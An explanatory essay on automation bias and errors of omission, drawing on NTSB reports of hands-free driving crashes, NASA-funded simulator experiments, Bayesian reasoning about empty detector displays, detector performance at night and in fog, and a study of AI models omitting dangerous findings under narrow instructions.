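# Automation Bias and Errors of Omission: Why an Empty Display Is Read as a Clear Road

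## What does it mean to miss something because the machine did not flag it?

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of looking for information oneself. It can affect anyone who supervises a detector, an automated system that determines whether an object or event is present, such as a pilot with a warning panel, a radiologist whose software marks suspicious spots on a scan, or a driver whose car keeps its own lane and distance. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person fails to notice or act on a problem because the detector did not report it.

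On the night of February 24, 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, using BlueCruise, a Ford feature that steers, holds the speed, and on certain highways lets the driver take his hands off the wheel. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of him saw it and moved over. Neither the man nor his car braked or steered away, and the Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing its driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records. Automatic emergency braking was on but never triggered, because the system did not detect a hazard ahead.

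Many cars of this kind also draw the road on a screen, with a symbol for each vehicle the detector has found. This picture is a rendered scene, which means a computer draws it from stored data or from the detector's findings. An obstacle the detector misses gets no symbol. A driver who checked the screen just before a crash like this one would see lane lines, his own car and clear road.

The San Antonio driver was probably looking away from the road. In the last five seconds before the crash, his eyes were mostly on the centre screen, where the navigation directions would have been, and he glanced at the road for a total of 0.4 seconds at most. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told the police. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation, and named the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause.

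### The terms

The Honda's driver died because both the detector and the man supervising it failed. The detector's failure was a miss, meaning that it did not report a real hazard, and the man made the error of omission. A detector can also give a false alarm by reporting a hazard that isn't there. If a car mistakes an overpass for a stopped truck and sounds an alert, and the driver responds by braking hard in fast traffic, he has made an error of commission, which means following an automated instruction or alert that is wrong.

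How much a detector's silence should reassure a driver depends on the detector's sensitivity and the base rate of the hazard. Sensitivity is the share of real hazards that the detector reports, so a detector that reports 95 of every 100 stopped cars has a sensitivity of 95%. The base rate is how often a hazard is present on the road, regardless of what the detector reports. For a stopped car in the middle lane of an interstate, it is very low.

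Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its known reliability warrants. It is a habit that lasts minutes or months, whereas an error of omission is a single event, and either can occur without the other. A complacent driver can hardly look up and still get home safely because the road is empty, while a driver who checks as often as is reasonable may miss an obstacle that appears during a glance at the mirror. The definition also assumes that someone can say how much checking is warranted, which is hard to do.

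The word "because" in the definition of an error of omission implies a causal claim, that the person would have noticed the problem without the detector. Nobody can rerun that night in San Antonio with BlueCruise off, and a man reading a map at 75 mph in an ordinary car might also have hit the Honda. A single crash can illustrate the error, but establishing it takes experiments that compare people who have a detector with people who do not.

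### What Level 2 and Level 3 ask of the driver

Carmakers and regulators describe driving automation on a scale from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), set out in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) by ISO and the engineering society SAE International. BlueCruise is Level 2, or partial automation, which means the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. According to SAE International's summary chart (2021), Level 2 drivers must "constantly supervise" and steer, brake or accelerate as needed. They must also be ready to take control with or without warning, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *levels of automation*. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under limited conditions, such as heavy freeway traffic, and the person must drive when the car requests it. According to CleanTechnica's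 *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), the Level 3 handover is not immediate, so an inattentive driver has some time to get ready.

A silent failure is a failure of automation that comes with no warning or request to take over. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in a car, where the automation keeps driving and issues no request even though its internal representation no longer matches the road. At Level 3, the request is what brings the person back to driving, so the arrangement fails without it. Level 2 allows for silent failures because the driver is supposed to be watching anyway. A Level 2 driver who has stopped watching is still responsible for doing so, since ISO and SAE International state explicitly that someone who neglects the driver's role still has it.

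### From the road to the driver

A driver can learn of a stopped car by seeing it through the windscreen or on a display. The car appears on the display only if the sensor picks it up, the detector recognises it, the detection passes the reporting threshold, and the software draws it. In an error of omission, one of these steps fails and the driver misses the car because they relied on the display in place of their own view of the road.

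The first failure can occur at the sensor, when it does not detect a hazard. The Mach-E had five radar units and a forward camera, and its owner's manual warned of limited detection of vehicles without tail lights at night. Sometimes there is no signal to detect. Wang and colleagues describe one such hazard, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Neither the camera nor the driver can see the pedestrian before then, but a driver can see the parked vehicle from about 70 metres away and guess that someone may be behind it.

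Next, the detector has to turn the signal into an object. Eight days after San Antonio, another Mach-E on BlueCruise, with a driver who had been drinking, ran into a stopped Hyundai in Philadelphia and killed two people. Forward-camera images recovered by the NTSB show that one second before impact, a vehicle was in view about 100 feet ahead, with what appeared to be a person beside it. The records show no braking by the car or the driver, so having an object in the image is evidently not enough. The detector itself failed in an earlier crash. In March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, drove at 69 mph into the side of a truck that was crossing the highway. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports Tesla's explanation that the vision system did not consistently detect and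 track the truck, and that the camera and radar never agreed on an object.

A system can also miss an obstacle because of its reporting threshold. Detectors usually produce a degree of confidence that an object is present, and an engineer decides how much confidence is enough for the system to act or issue an alert. A low threshold makes the car brake for shadows, while a high one makes it fail to report some real obstacles. No threshold eliminates both problems, and only a better sensor or detector eases the tradeoff.

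Each function in the Mach-E had its own threshold for responding to an object. The collision warning could sound on radar evidence alone if the object was moving. Emergency braking needed high confidence from radar and camera together, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night. Above 65 mph, the cruise control did not slow for a stationary vehicle even when the sensors had detected one. Ford chose this because signs, overpasses and bridge abutments can be mistaken for stopped cars, and a car that brakes for no reason endangers the traffic around it. A system can therefore detect a hazard and, by design, not respond to it.

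The same car had a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's gaze, and its threshold failed in a similar way. The system gave an alert after the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but any forward glance of 0.2 seconds or more reset the clock. It classed the driver as attentive during the five seconds before the San Antonio crash.

Losses along the route multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sensors register 98% of hazards, that the detector picks out 95% of those, and that 97% of what it picks out clears the threshold. Sensitivity is then the product:

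0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.90

Each stage looks excellent taken alone, and the three together lose one hazard in ten.

An object that clears the detection threshold must still be shown on the screen. The display that Wang and colleagues built for a driving simulator draws a bounding box, a frame showing that the detector has recognised something, around each object. The boxes are yellow for lights and signs, blue for pedestrians, and red for vehicles and obstacles. Another version draws the car's planned path. Designers decide which objects get a symbol and at what distance, so the driver sees no symbol for anything they leave out, even if the detector recognised it. A person or object shown on the screen can still be in danger if the planned path runs straight through it. In that case the display is correct and the fault lies in the planning.

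The last link is the person, who may not look at the screen or the road, or may look and not take in what is there.

In the San Antonio crash, nobody can say at which point the Ford's system missed the Honda. One of the Ford's modules should have stored which sensors had detected a vehicle ahead, and with what confidence, but it saved nothing from the crash. Ford suggested this may have been because the impact cut the module's power.

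### Three meanings of a blank patch

A display may show a stretch of road as empty because the sensors covered it and nothing was there. On an ordinary drive, this is nearly always the reason.

The patch may also be blank because the sensors covered the stretch but the detector missed an object on it. According to Tesla, this happened at Delray Beach, where the truck was in plain view of the camera but the software could not keep tracking it.

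A system may also give no warning because it never checked that stretch of road for that kind of object. The place may be beyond the sensors' range, the relevant function may be off, or the designers may not have given the detector a category for the object. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing truck in Florida. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reports the NTSB's finding that the car's control system could not identify such a truck and was not designed to. When another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing truck at Delray Beach nearly three years later, there were two explanations for the missing warning. The vision system lost track of the truck, and Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed the collision warning and emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic.

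The difference between a missed object and an unchecked one matters in practice. A detector that misses a car in one frame may well catch it in the next, as the distance closes. A detector with no category for crossing trucks will miss every one of them, yet its overall sensitivity can still be high. Suppose that crossing trucks make up 2 of every 100 hazards and that the detector reports none of them but 97% of everything else. Its overall sensitivity is still 95%, but a driver facing a crossing truck will get no warning from it.

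A display generally looks the same whether the lane is empty, the detector missed a truck, or the truck is of a kind the detector does not handle. This is mainly because the program drawing the scene works from a list of detected objects. None of the three cases adds an entry to that list, so the program has nothing to draw and no record of why.

No display can fully make up for a missed object, because the detector has no detection to report. But there are often partial signs, such as a score just under the threshold or a disagreement between camera and radar, and a screen could show these as a smudge or a question mark. These marks would add clutter, and many would not correspond to a real object. Wang and colleagues left confidence scores off their display to reduce the driver's mental effort, and when their simulated car misses a pedestrian, no box appears.

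Unchecked road should be easier to show on a screen than a missing category of hazard, because the designers know beforehand how far the sensors reach and which functions the driver can turn off. On the Mach-E, the driver could disable emergency braking and leave BlueCruise running. The car's crash records distinguish "switched off" from "no hazard detected", which the NTSB notes is useful to an investigator who wants to know why a car did not brake. A screen could make the same distinction for the driver, and it could grey out the road beyond the sensors' range. A missing category has no location to shade, so it has to be described in words, which in practice go into the owner's manual. Ford's manual for the Mach-E did not specifically mention that above 65 mph the cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle.

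## Do people miss more when an automated monitor is watching too?

In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found that students with an automated monitor failed to respond to 41% of the events it did not report, compared with 3% of the same events for students without a monitor. Aviation Today, a trade publication, called the study, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, the first direct comparison of the same cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help.

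### The task

According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, eighty undergraduates took part for course credit, each alone in a cubicle with a computer and a box of buttons. In the top right of the screen, they used a joystick to keep the symbol for their own aircraft lined up with a drifting circle. This task never stopped and needed the most constant attention. In the bottom right, a pink square crossed a map, and each time it passed a red or blue triangle the student had to press the button of the matching colour, as if radioing in a position. The bottom left held a set of gauges. When one gauge went into its red zone, the student pressed that gauge's button, and when three did so together, the student pressed a reset button. A gauge that the student ignored went back to normal by itself after ten seconds, leaving no trace of the problem on the screen.

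Half of the students also had the aid, which announced events and gave instructions at the top left of the screen. Everyone flew two short practice flights, then eight flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds. These eight flights contained 100 events, or one every 40 seconds on average. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. It gave a wrong instruction on six and no message on another six: two triangles, two single gauges and two resets.

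The experimenters told the aided students that the aid might miss some events or give faulty information about others, but that the other instruments were 100% accurate. When questioned at the end, all of these students remembered that the instruments were accurate, so they knew the correct information was on the same 14-inch monitor.

### What they missed and what they gained

Students with the aid missed 2.44 of its six silent events on average, and students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the aided students would have missed about 0.18 events without the aid, and having it caused the other 2.26 misses, or 93% of their total. This comparison shows the causal link that the definition of an error of omission requires, at least for a group of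 people.

In the NASA report, Skitka writes that the aided students were 65% accurate on the six silent events, but they missed an average of 2.44, which makes their accuracy 59%. Aviation Today, reporting on the published paper, gives a miss rate of 41%, which matches that average, and says students followed the aid's wrong instructions 65% of the time. They followed 3.92 of six, which is 65%, so the figure in the NASA report is probably the rate for errors of commission, misplaced in a sentence about omissions.

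The other oddity is that the test of missed events has 62 degrees of freedom, while the tests of overall performance have 77. Degrees of freedom normally reflect how many people a test includes, but the 62 is more likely to be a misprint, or a by-product of extra factors in the analysis, than a sign that about 15 students dropped out of the most important comparison. With the averages and variance that Skitka reports, 64 students could not produce a test statistic above about 36. Hers is 44.32, which is almost exactly what 79 students would give.

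The aid also helped a lot. The table shows the average number of correct responses in each group. For the silent events, it shows the number that students noticed.

| What the aid did | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct message | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| No message | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 (implied) |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

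The aided students gained about 11.2 responses from correct messages. They lost 2.3 when the aid was silent and 3.9 when it gave wrong instructions, which leaves the net advantage of five. If only the total matters, the aid is worth using. But they lost about 0.38 of a response per silent event and gained about 0.13 per correct message, so one silence cancelled the benefit of about three correct messages. Every event counted the same in this task, but on a road a single missed hazard can outweigh many small improvements.

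The scoring makes these comparisons a little rough. On the six silent events, any response counted as detection, even a press of the wrong button, because the experimenters wanted to know whether the student had noticed anything. Ordinary events required the correct response. The unaided students received no messages, so they couldn't tell the six events from the rest, yet they scored 97% on the six and only 82% on the 88 ordinary events. Much of that difference presumably comes from the looser standard. That standard applied equally to both groups, so comparing 2.44 with 0.18 is fair, but comparing the 97% with the 83.68% is not. The unaided total also adds up only if Skitka credited those students with all six of the wrong-instruction events, since they had no instruction to follow. Scoring those events like ordinary ones would have lowered their total by about one point and made the aid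 look slightly better.

Skitka remarks that the aided students performed almost exactly as well as the aid, which was right on 88 of 100 events. They responded wrongly to about five of its 88 correct messages and correctly in between five and six of the 12 cases where it failed. These differences happen to nearly cancel, so the similar scores don't mean that the students simply copied the aid.

The aid does not seem to have freed the students to do anything else better, which might have offset their misses on the gauges. Their joystick tracking was not significantly more accurate than the other group's, and both groups rated the session as equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard.

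### Did they trust the aid too much?

The students relied on the aid to watch for events even though they underestimated its reliability. When the experimenters asked them afterwards how often it had notified them of events, their average estimate was about 81%, and the true figure was 94%. They also estimated that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. Overrating the aid therefore doesn't seem to explain why they relied on it. They believed it missed nearly one event in five, which gave them a good reason to check the gauges.

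*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two explanations for automation bias in the research literature. The first is that people trust automation more than its reliability warrants. The second is that they use the aid's output, or its silence, to save themselves the effort of searching for information. People can do this even if they think poorly of the aid, much as they skim a summary they know to be sloppy because the full document is long. The low reliability estimates fit the effort-saving explanation better.

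The two accounts may also apply at different moments, with trust affecting what people do with contrary evidence they have seen, and effort affecting whether they see it. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, early work by Skitka's group found that when all the data were easy to get, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed advice that contradicted the data. Attention and effort mattered more when information was harder to get. The students' omissions probably came mostly from not seeing the evidence, since a student who had noticed a needle in the red zone only had to press a button and had no message from the aid to argue against.

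The questionnaire offers some support for this. Aided students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of omission, with a correlation of 0.44. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) For errors of commission, the correlation was 0.66. The correlation for omissions accounts for about a fifth of the variation between students, and with only 39 of them, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.66. The students also answered after the session, so those who had stopped watching the gauges may have described that behaviour as off-loading responsibility, which would restate the error without explaining it.

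Trust in the aid still matters, but the text of the NASA report is misleading about how. Skitka writes that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the overall picture "somewhat contradictory" because students who believed that the aid improved their accuracy made more errors. But her table of correlations lists the percentage of events that students thought the aid had missed and the percentage of its instructions that they thought were inappropriate. Both have negative correlations with errors, between −0.28 and −0.44, so students who thought that the aid failed more often made fewer errors. On this reading the contradiction disappears, since every row that concerns faith in the aid links more faith to more errors. The table could itself contain a labelling mistake, but it agrees with the other results and the sentence in the text does not.

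Students as a group underrated the aid, but those who rated it higher tended to miss more. Trust could therefore be one reason some people check less than others. But the causation could also run the other way. A student who catches a silent failure learns that the aid has failed, while one who misses it may never find out, so better watchers would report more failures because they had seen more. This cannot fully explain the estimates, which were not counts of the failures students had seen. The average student noticed between three and four silent failures in 100 events but guessed that there had been almost 19.

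### Pilots

Professional pilots may behave differently from students with ten minutes of practice. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in *Automation bias* on pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights that included events with opportunities for errors of omission and commission. In an example of an omission error from Jovchevski and colleagues, the aircraft drifts from its planned altitude, the system gives no alert, and the pilot, relying on the autopilot, does not notice that the altimeter and the flight plan disagree.

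According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the 1998 paper found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. One possible reason is that experienced pilots have made thousands of checks that turned up nothing, and have learned to expect that result. But experience is correlated with age, training and the aircraft a pilot first flew, so the finding does not show that experience itself causes the difference.

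The researchers varied whether pilots had to account for their performance. This made no significant difference, although pilots who felt accountable anyway checked more and made fewer errors. The researchers did not vary whether the pilots had automation, so the study shows that trained people make these errors but, unlike the student experiment, cannot show what share of them the automation caused. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and others that made such a comparison for wrong advice. A checklist advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, and 75% of those with an automated checklist did so, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one.

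In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been present. Simulator trials by the same research group, described in Aviation Today, suggest how this might happen. Pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, then stated in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A pilot who believes this and knows he shut the engine down could easily remember confirming indicators that were not there.

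After an error of omission, the matching false memory would be of having looked and seen nothing. A driver who insists after a crash that the road was clear may sincerely believe it without having looked. For the San Antonio crash, investigators had the car's record of where the driver's eyes were pointing, which is much better evidence than his memory. The memory result is another reason to be cautious about questionnaires, including the one Skitka's students filled in.

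### From the simulator to the road

Low stakes alone do not explain the result of the student experiment, because the unaided students also had nothing at stake and missed only 3%. Low stakes may have made the effect bigger, though, since people who care little about a task are quicker to leave it to a machine. There is also some direct evidence that students can stand in for pilots. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports parallel experiments on students and commercial pilots. In both groups, the people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

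The effect has appeared more than once. In a later experiment in the same NASA report, Skitka gave the aid to all 144 students, and they missed an average of 1.85 of six silent events, or 31%. A second crew member, extra training and an on-screen reminder to verify made no significant difference. This experiment had no unaided group, but 31% is far above the earlier unaided rate of 3%.

The size of the effect is much harder to apply to a car. Some features of the task probably made the students' errors more likely than a driver's would be. The aid gave them exact instructions, and Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review in which Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends specific actions instead of supporting the person's own analysis. A dashboard screen that only shows the surrounding vehicles doesn't recommend any action. The joystick task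 also took up some of the students' visual attention, whereas a driver whose car is steering itself has no such competing task unless he is using his phone.

Other features made the task easier than driving. The gauges were never wrong, and a needle in a red zone is easier to recognise than an unlit car at night. Something happened every 40 seconds, which gave the students constant practice at responding, whereas a driver can go months without meeting a stopped car in his lane. The session also involved little more than an hour of flying. The experiment is strong evidence that an aid can cause people to miss things they would otherwise have noticed, but the 41% figure comes from one screen, one aid and one group of undergraduates.

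### Silence and wrong advice

Much of the current concern about automation bias is about AI, which can mislead people by giving a wrong answer or by leaving something out. Wrong answers are easier to study because a researcher can show people an incorrect recommendation and count how many follow it. Those errors all involve the aid, but people can miss things with or without one, so a study of omissions also needs an unaided group for comparison. It also needs an aid that is right often enough for people to rely on it.

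The NASA experiments suggest that the results for wrong advice do not transfer neatly to silence. The same students, with the same aid, followed 65% of its wrong instructions and missed 41% of the events on which it was silent. In the later experiment, teaching students about both errors reduced errors of commission but left omissions unchanged. A wrong instruction puts something on the screen that a person can doubt and compare with the gauges, but when the aid is silent, the person has to think of looking without any prompt.

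*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, separated the two errors outside aviation. Participants prescribed medicines with software that issues alerts about prescribing errors. They missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were clinically incorrect. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so the software brought both benefit and harm, as in the flight task. Interruptions and more complex tasks had no effect on either error, contrary to what the researchers expected. This counts against the idea that people miss unflagged problems only when they are overloaded.

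The subject has widened in more recent work. Conti and Romeo (2025) review automation bias in collaboration between people and AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also includes it, but covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A detector of stopped cars does a much narrower job, and its omissions are easier to count because a car was either in the lane or not. When a chatbot summarises a long document, people can reasonably disagree about what it should have mentioned, so a researcher has to settle that before counting misses.

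*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) uses evidence about wrong advice to support a prediction about missing advice. It examines AI models that leave out safety-critical findings when given a particular task, although they would otherwise report them. The paper predicts that a clinician who relies on such a model will not recover the missing finding independently. It cites a 2012 systematic review, which it summarises as finding that clinicians defer to automated advice even when it is wrong. That finding is about errors of commission, not the errors of omission that the paper predicts. The prediction may well be right, but the student experiment supports it better than the review does. Measuring the effect would require applying the design that Skitka's group used to clinicians. One group would read cases with the model's report, another would read the same cases without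 it, and researchers would count the findings each group missed.

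## How much does an empty display tell you about the road?

An empty display is evidence that the road is clear, and strong evidence if the detector is good, but it is not proof. The remaining doubt depends on the base rate of hazards (p), the detector's sensitivity (s), and its false-alarm rate (f), the share of clear stretches of road on which it reports a hazard.

Divide a road into stretches, each of which either contains a hazard or doesn't. A display can be empty because there is a hazard and the detector misses it, which has probability p(1 − s), or because there is no hazard and the detector gives no false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance of a hazard behind an empty display is the first probability as a share of the two together:

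P(hazard | silence) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The vertical bar means "given", and the formula applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability using evidence.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 stretch of road in 100 contains a hazard, and that the detector reports 95% of hazards and gives a false alarm on 2% of empty stretches. In 100,000 stretches there are 1,000 hazards, of which the detector reports 950 and misses 50. On the 99,000 empty stretches it gives 1,980 false alarms and shows nothing 97,020 times. The display is therefore empty 97,070 times, and 50 of those stretches contain a hazard. When the display is empty, the chance of a hazard is about 1 in 1,940, compared with 1 in 100 before the driver looks at the screen.

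Nearly all of that reassurance comes from the detector's sensitivity. If the false-alarm rate were 20% instead of 2%, the chance that the road is not clear when the display is empty would still be only 1 in 1,585, whereas raising the sensitivity to 99% would cut it to about 1 in 9,700. False alarms matter far more when the detector reports something. In the example, only 950 of its 2,930 reports are correct, or about a third. A driver could reasonably conclude that the detector gives many false alarms, but could infer very little from that about how far to trust an empty display.

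### Hazards of an unfamiliar kind

The calculation treats all hazards as equally easy to detect. Suppose instead that a tenth of them are unfamiliar, such as an overturned trailer, and that the detector catches only 20% of these. Of the 1,000 hazards, it then misses 45 of the 900 familiar ones and 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. That makes 125 misses, 64% of them unfamiliar hazards, and the chance of a hazard when the display is empty rises to about 1 in 777.

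An empty display is much stronger evidence against a familiar hazard than against an unfamiliar one. The chance of a familiar hazard starts at 1 in 111 and falls to about 1 in 2,160 when the display is empty. The chance of an unfamiliar hazard starts at 1 in 1,000 and falls only to about 1 in 1,210, so the driver has learned almost nothing about it. If the detector had no category for unfamiliar hazards and never reported them, an empty display would slightly raise the chance of one, to 1 in 972, because it would rule out some of the other possibilities but not this one.

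As with the crossing trucks, an average sensitivity can mislead even when it is correct. Suppose a detector catches 98.9% of familiar hazards and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and one hazard in 20 is unfamiliar. Its average sensitivity is 95%, as in the first example, and the chance of a hazard behind an empty display is still 1 in 1,940. But four out of five of the hazards it misses are unfamiliar. The average is therefore a fair guide for someone insuring a large number of ordinary drives, but a poor one for a driver who has just come upon something strange. If the engineers measured the 95% on test pictures with few strange objects in them, the average itself is too high.

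The small chance of a missed hazard on each stretch also adds up over a long drive. If the chance is 1 in 1,940 each time and the stretches are independent, a driver who passes 1,000 stretches with an empty display has about a 40% chance of having met at least one missed hazard. At 1 in 777, it is about 72%. Hazards on real roads are usually much rarer. If there is one hazard in 100,000 miles and the detector reports 95% of them, it misses one every 2 million miles. Someone driving 10,000 miles a year would encounter a miss once every 200 years on average. A fleet of a million such cars would have 5,000 misses a year, but nearly every driver in it would have experienced none.

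### Night, fog and buses

Assuming that misses are independent favors the detector, because misses tend to cluster in particular conditions. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) describes difficult cases as those that a detector's training data cover thinly. It distinguishes novel objects, which usually affect one part of an image, from factors such as weather.

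Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested how lighting affects misses by an unmodified off-the-shelf camera detector. With a reporting threshold that held misses to 20% of labelled objects on clear days, the detector missed between 28% and 36% at night. By the formula above, a hazard behind an empty display is therefore 1.4 to 1.8 times as likely at night as on a clear day, assuming hazards are equally common in both. In a separate set of bad-weather images, a single threshold for all conditions resulted in a 25% miss rate in fog.

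Lowering the threshold for night pictures brought the misses back within 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. With that many non-existent objects on it, a display would never be empty, so it could never reassure a driver that the road was clear. Switching thresholds with the weather would also require detecting the weather, and Taylor and colleagues could not isolate fog using the camera alone.

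They propose letting the engineer directly set λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. Let q be the probability that a candidate object is real. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as λ, the expected loss is λq for leaving the object off the screen and 1 − q for drawing it, so the software should draw it whenever q is at least 1/(1 + λ). An engineer who would accept four false alarms to avoid one miss should draw everything with at least a 20% chance of being real. The blank parts of that screen would still include candidates with a 19% chance of being real, as well as any objects that never became candidates.

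In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on only clear daytime pictures, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. All five did worst at night. The table gives the results for one of the strongest, YOLO11m.

| Object | Examples in training | Sensitivity, clear day | Sensitivity, night | Examples in night test |
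|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 139,549 | 76% | 60% | 2,000 |
| Person | 16,784 | 55% | 36% | 829 |
| Truck | 7,424 | 59% | 23% | 22 |
| Bus | 2,732 | 57% | 17% | 57 |

The number of training examples fits the results better than Mahin and colleagues' suggestion that cars hold up well because they are large and have a distinctive structure. Buses are larger than cars, yet the detector did worst on them. The rarer a kind of object was in training, the larger the share of daytime sensitivity the detector lost for it at night. With only four kinds of object and so few trucks and buses in the night test, this could be a coincidence. Some of the loss may also reflect different streets and vehicles, because the night pictures came from a different collection. But the fog pictures came from that collection too, and the detector's overall score in fog was no lower than on a clear day.

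Even the daytime figures are far below the 95% in the worked example. But they come from single still pictures, and a car's camera takes many pictures every second. If a detector caught a pedestrian in 55% of pictures, independently each time, it would miss him in all ten pictures of a ten-picture sequence only about once in 2,900 sequences. But consecutive pictures show the same man in the same dark coat and poor street lighting, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely. Repeated pictures help more when the view changes quickly.

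In this study, the detector's confidence scores gave no warning of these losses. The researchers compared YOLO11m's confidence in each object it reported with how often it was right. The average gap was about two percentage points on clear days and about one and a half at night, so its confidence was slightly more accurate at night, even though it missed far more objects then. The calculation includes only reported objects, so a missed pedestrian does not affect it.

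A manufacturer can add a second detector that looks for signs of poor visibility and alerts the driver. Tesla has one in Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that controls the car under the driver's supervision. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an upgraded investigation that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, it concerns nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system did not recognise that common road conditions had impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until just before impact.

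NHTSA found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had updated the visibility check, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine incidents. Because NHTSA started from crashes, its findings cannot show how often the check works. They do show that the check can fail at the same time as the camera it monitors, because the software can fail to detect the same glare that hides a car from the camera.

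### Hazards that nobody asked about

The sensitivity of an AI model that writes reports can depend on its instructions as well as the conditions. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* tests this by giving models the same case with different instructions. It takes its name from inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to notice something in plain view. In the best-known demonstration, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a film missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

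The main experiment used 64 written descriptions of scans. Each included a lung nodule and a separate dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung with pressure building in the chest. When told to report all clinically significant findings, four models mentioned the dangerous one essentially every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of them mentioned the dangerous finding.

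GPT-4o's sensitivity to the dangerous finding was about 100% under the open instruction and 8% under the nodule instruction. If one scan in 100 contained such a finding and the model gave no false alarms, a nodule report that didn't mention one would lower the chance of its being there only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 109. A reader might still find that report reassuring, because it is competent in every other way. In a later run, the two OpenAI models completed the nodule work-up in about nine cases out of ten and left out the dangerous finding in about eight out of ten.

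The effect was weaker in 36 written driving scenes with hazards such as a child entering the road. The models still mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of cases when told to report the status of the vehicle ahead, and in 8% to 33% when told to report only that vehicle. The paper's explanation is that a child in the road stands out more than a subtle finding on a scan, and that the driving task was less demanding.

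One objection is that a model told to report only the nodule is following instructions. The paper argues that people miss the gorilla for the same reason, because someone told them to count passes. This reply works better for the work-up instruction, which did not forbid mentioning anything else, than for the strict one, which did. Why the model left something out doesn't matter to someone relying on the report, as long as they know what the instruction was. They may not know if another department wrote it or the software supplied it automatically.

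Some of the numbers are also less reliable than they look. The study has a single author, and the two AI models that judged whether each response mentioned the finding read only its first 1,500 characters, so they would have counted a warning near the end of a long response as an omission. When the author reran the nodule instruction three weeks later and had the judges read whole responses, the OpenAI models mentioned the finding in 19% to 20% of cases, about twice the original rate but still very low.

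The models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the finding in 83% to 96% of cases despite the narrow instructions, while GPT-5 never did in the cases where it produced a usable answer, though it gave only nine usable pairs of answers for the work-up instruction. Results this uneven cannot predict how an untested model will behave. They apply even less directly to a car's detector, which looks for a fixed set of objects and takes no written instructions. The paper's suggestion that such detectors will under-report hazards outside their specification is plausible, and the figures for buses at night are consistent with it, but the experiments did not test it.

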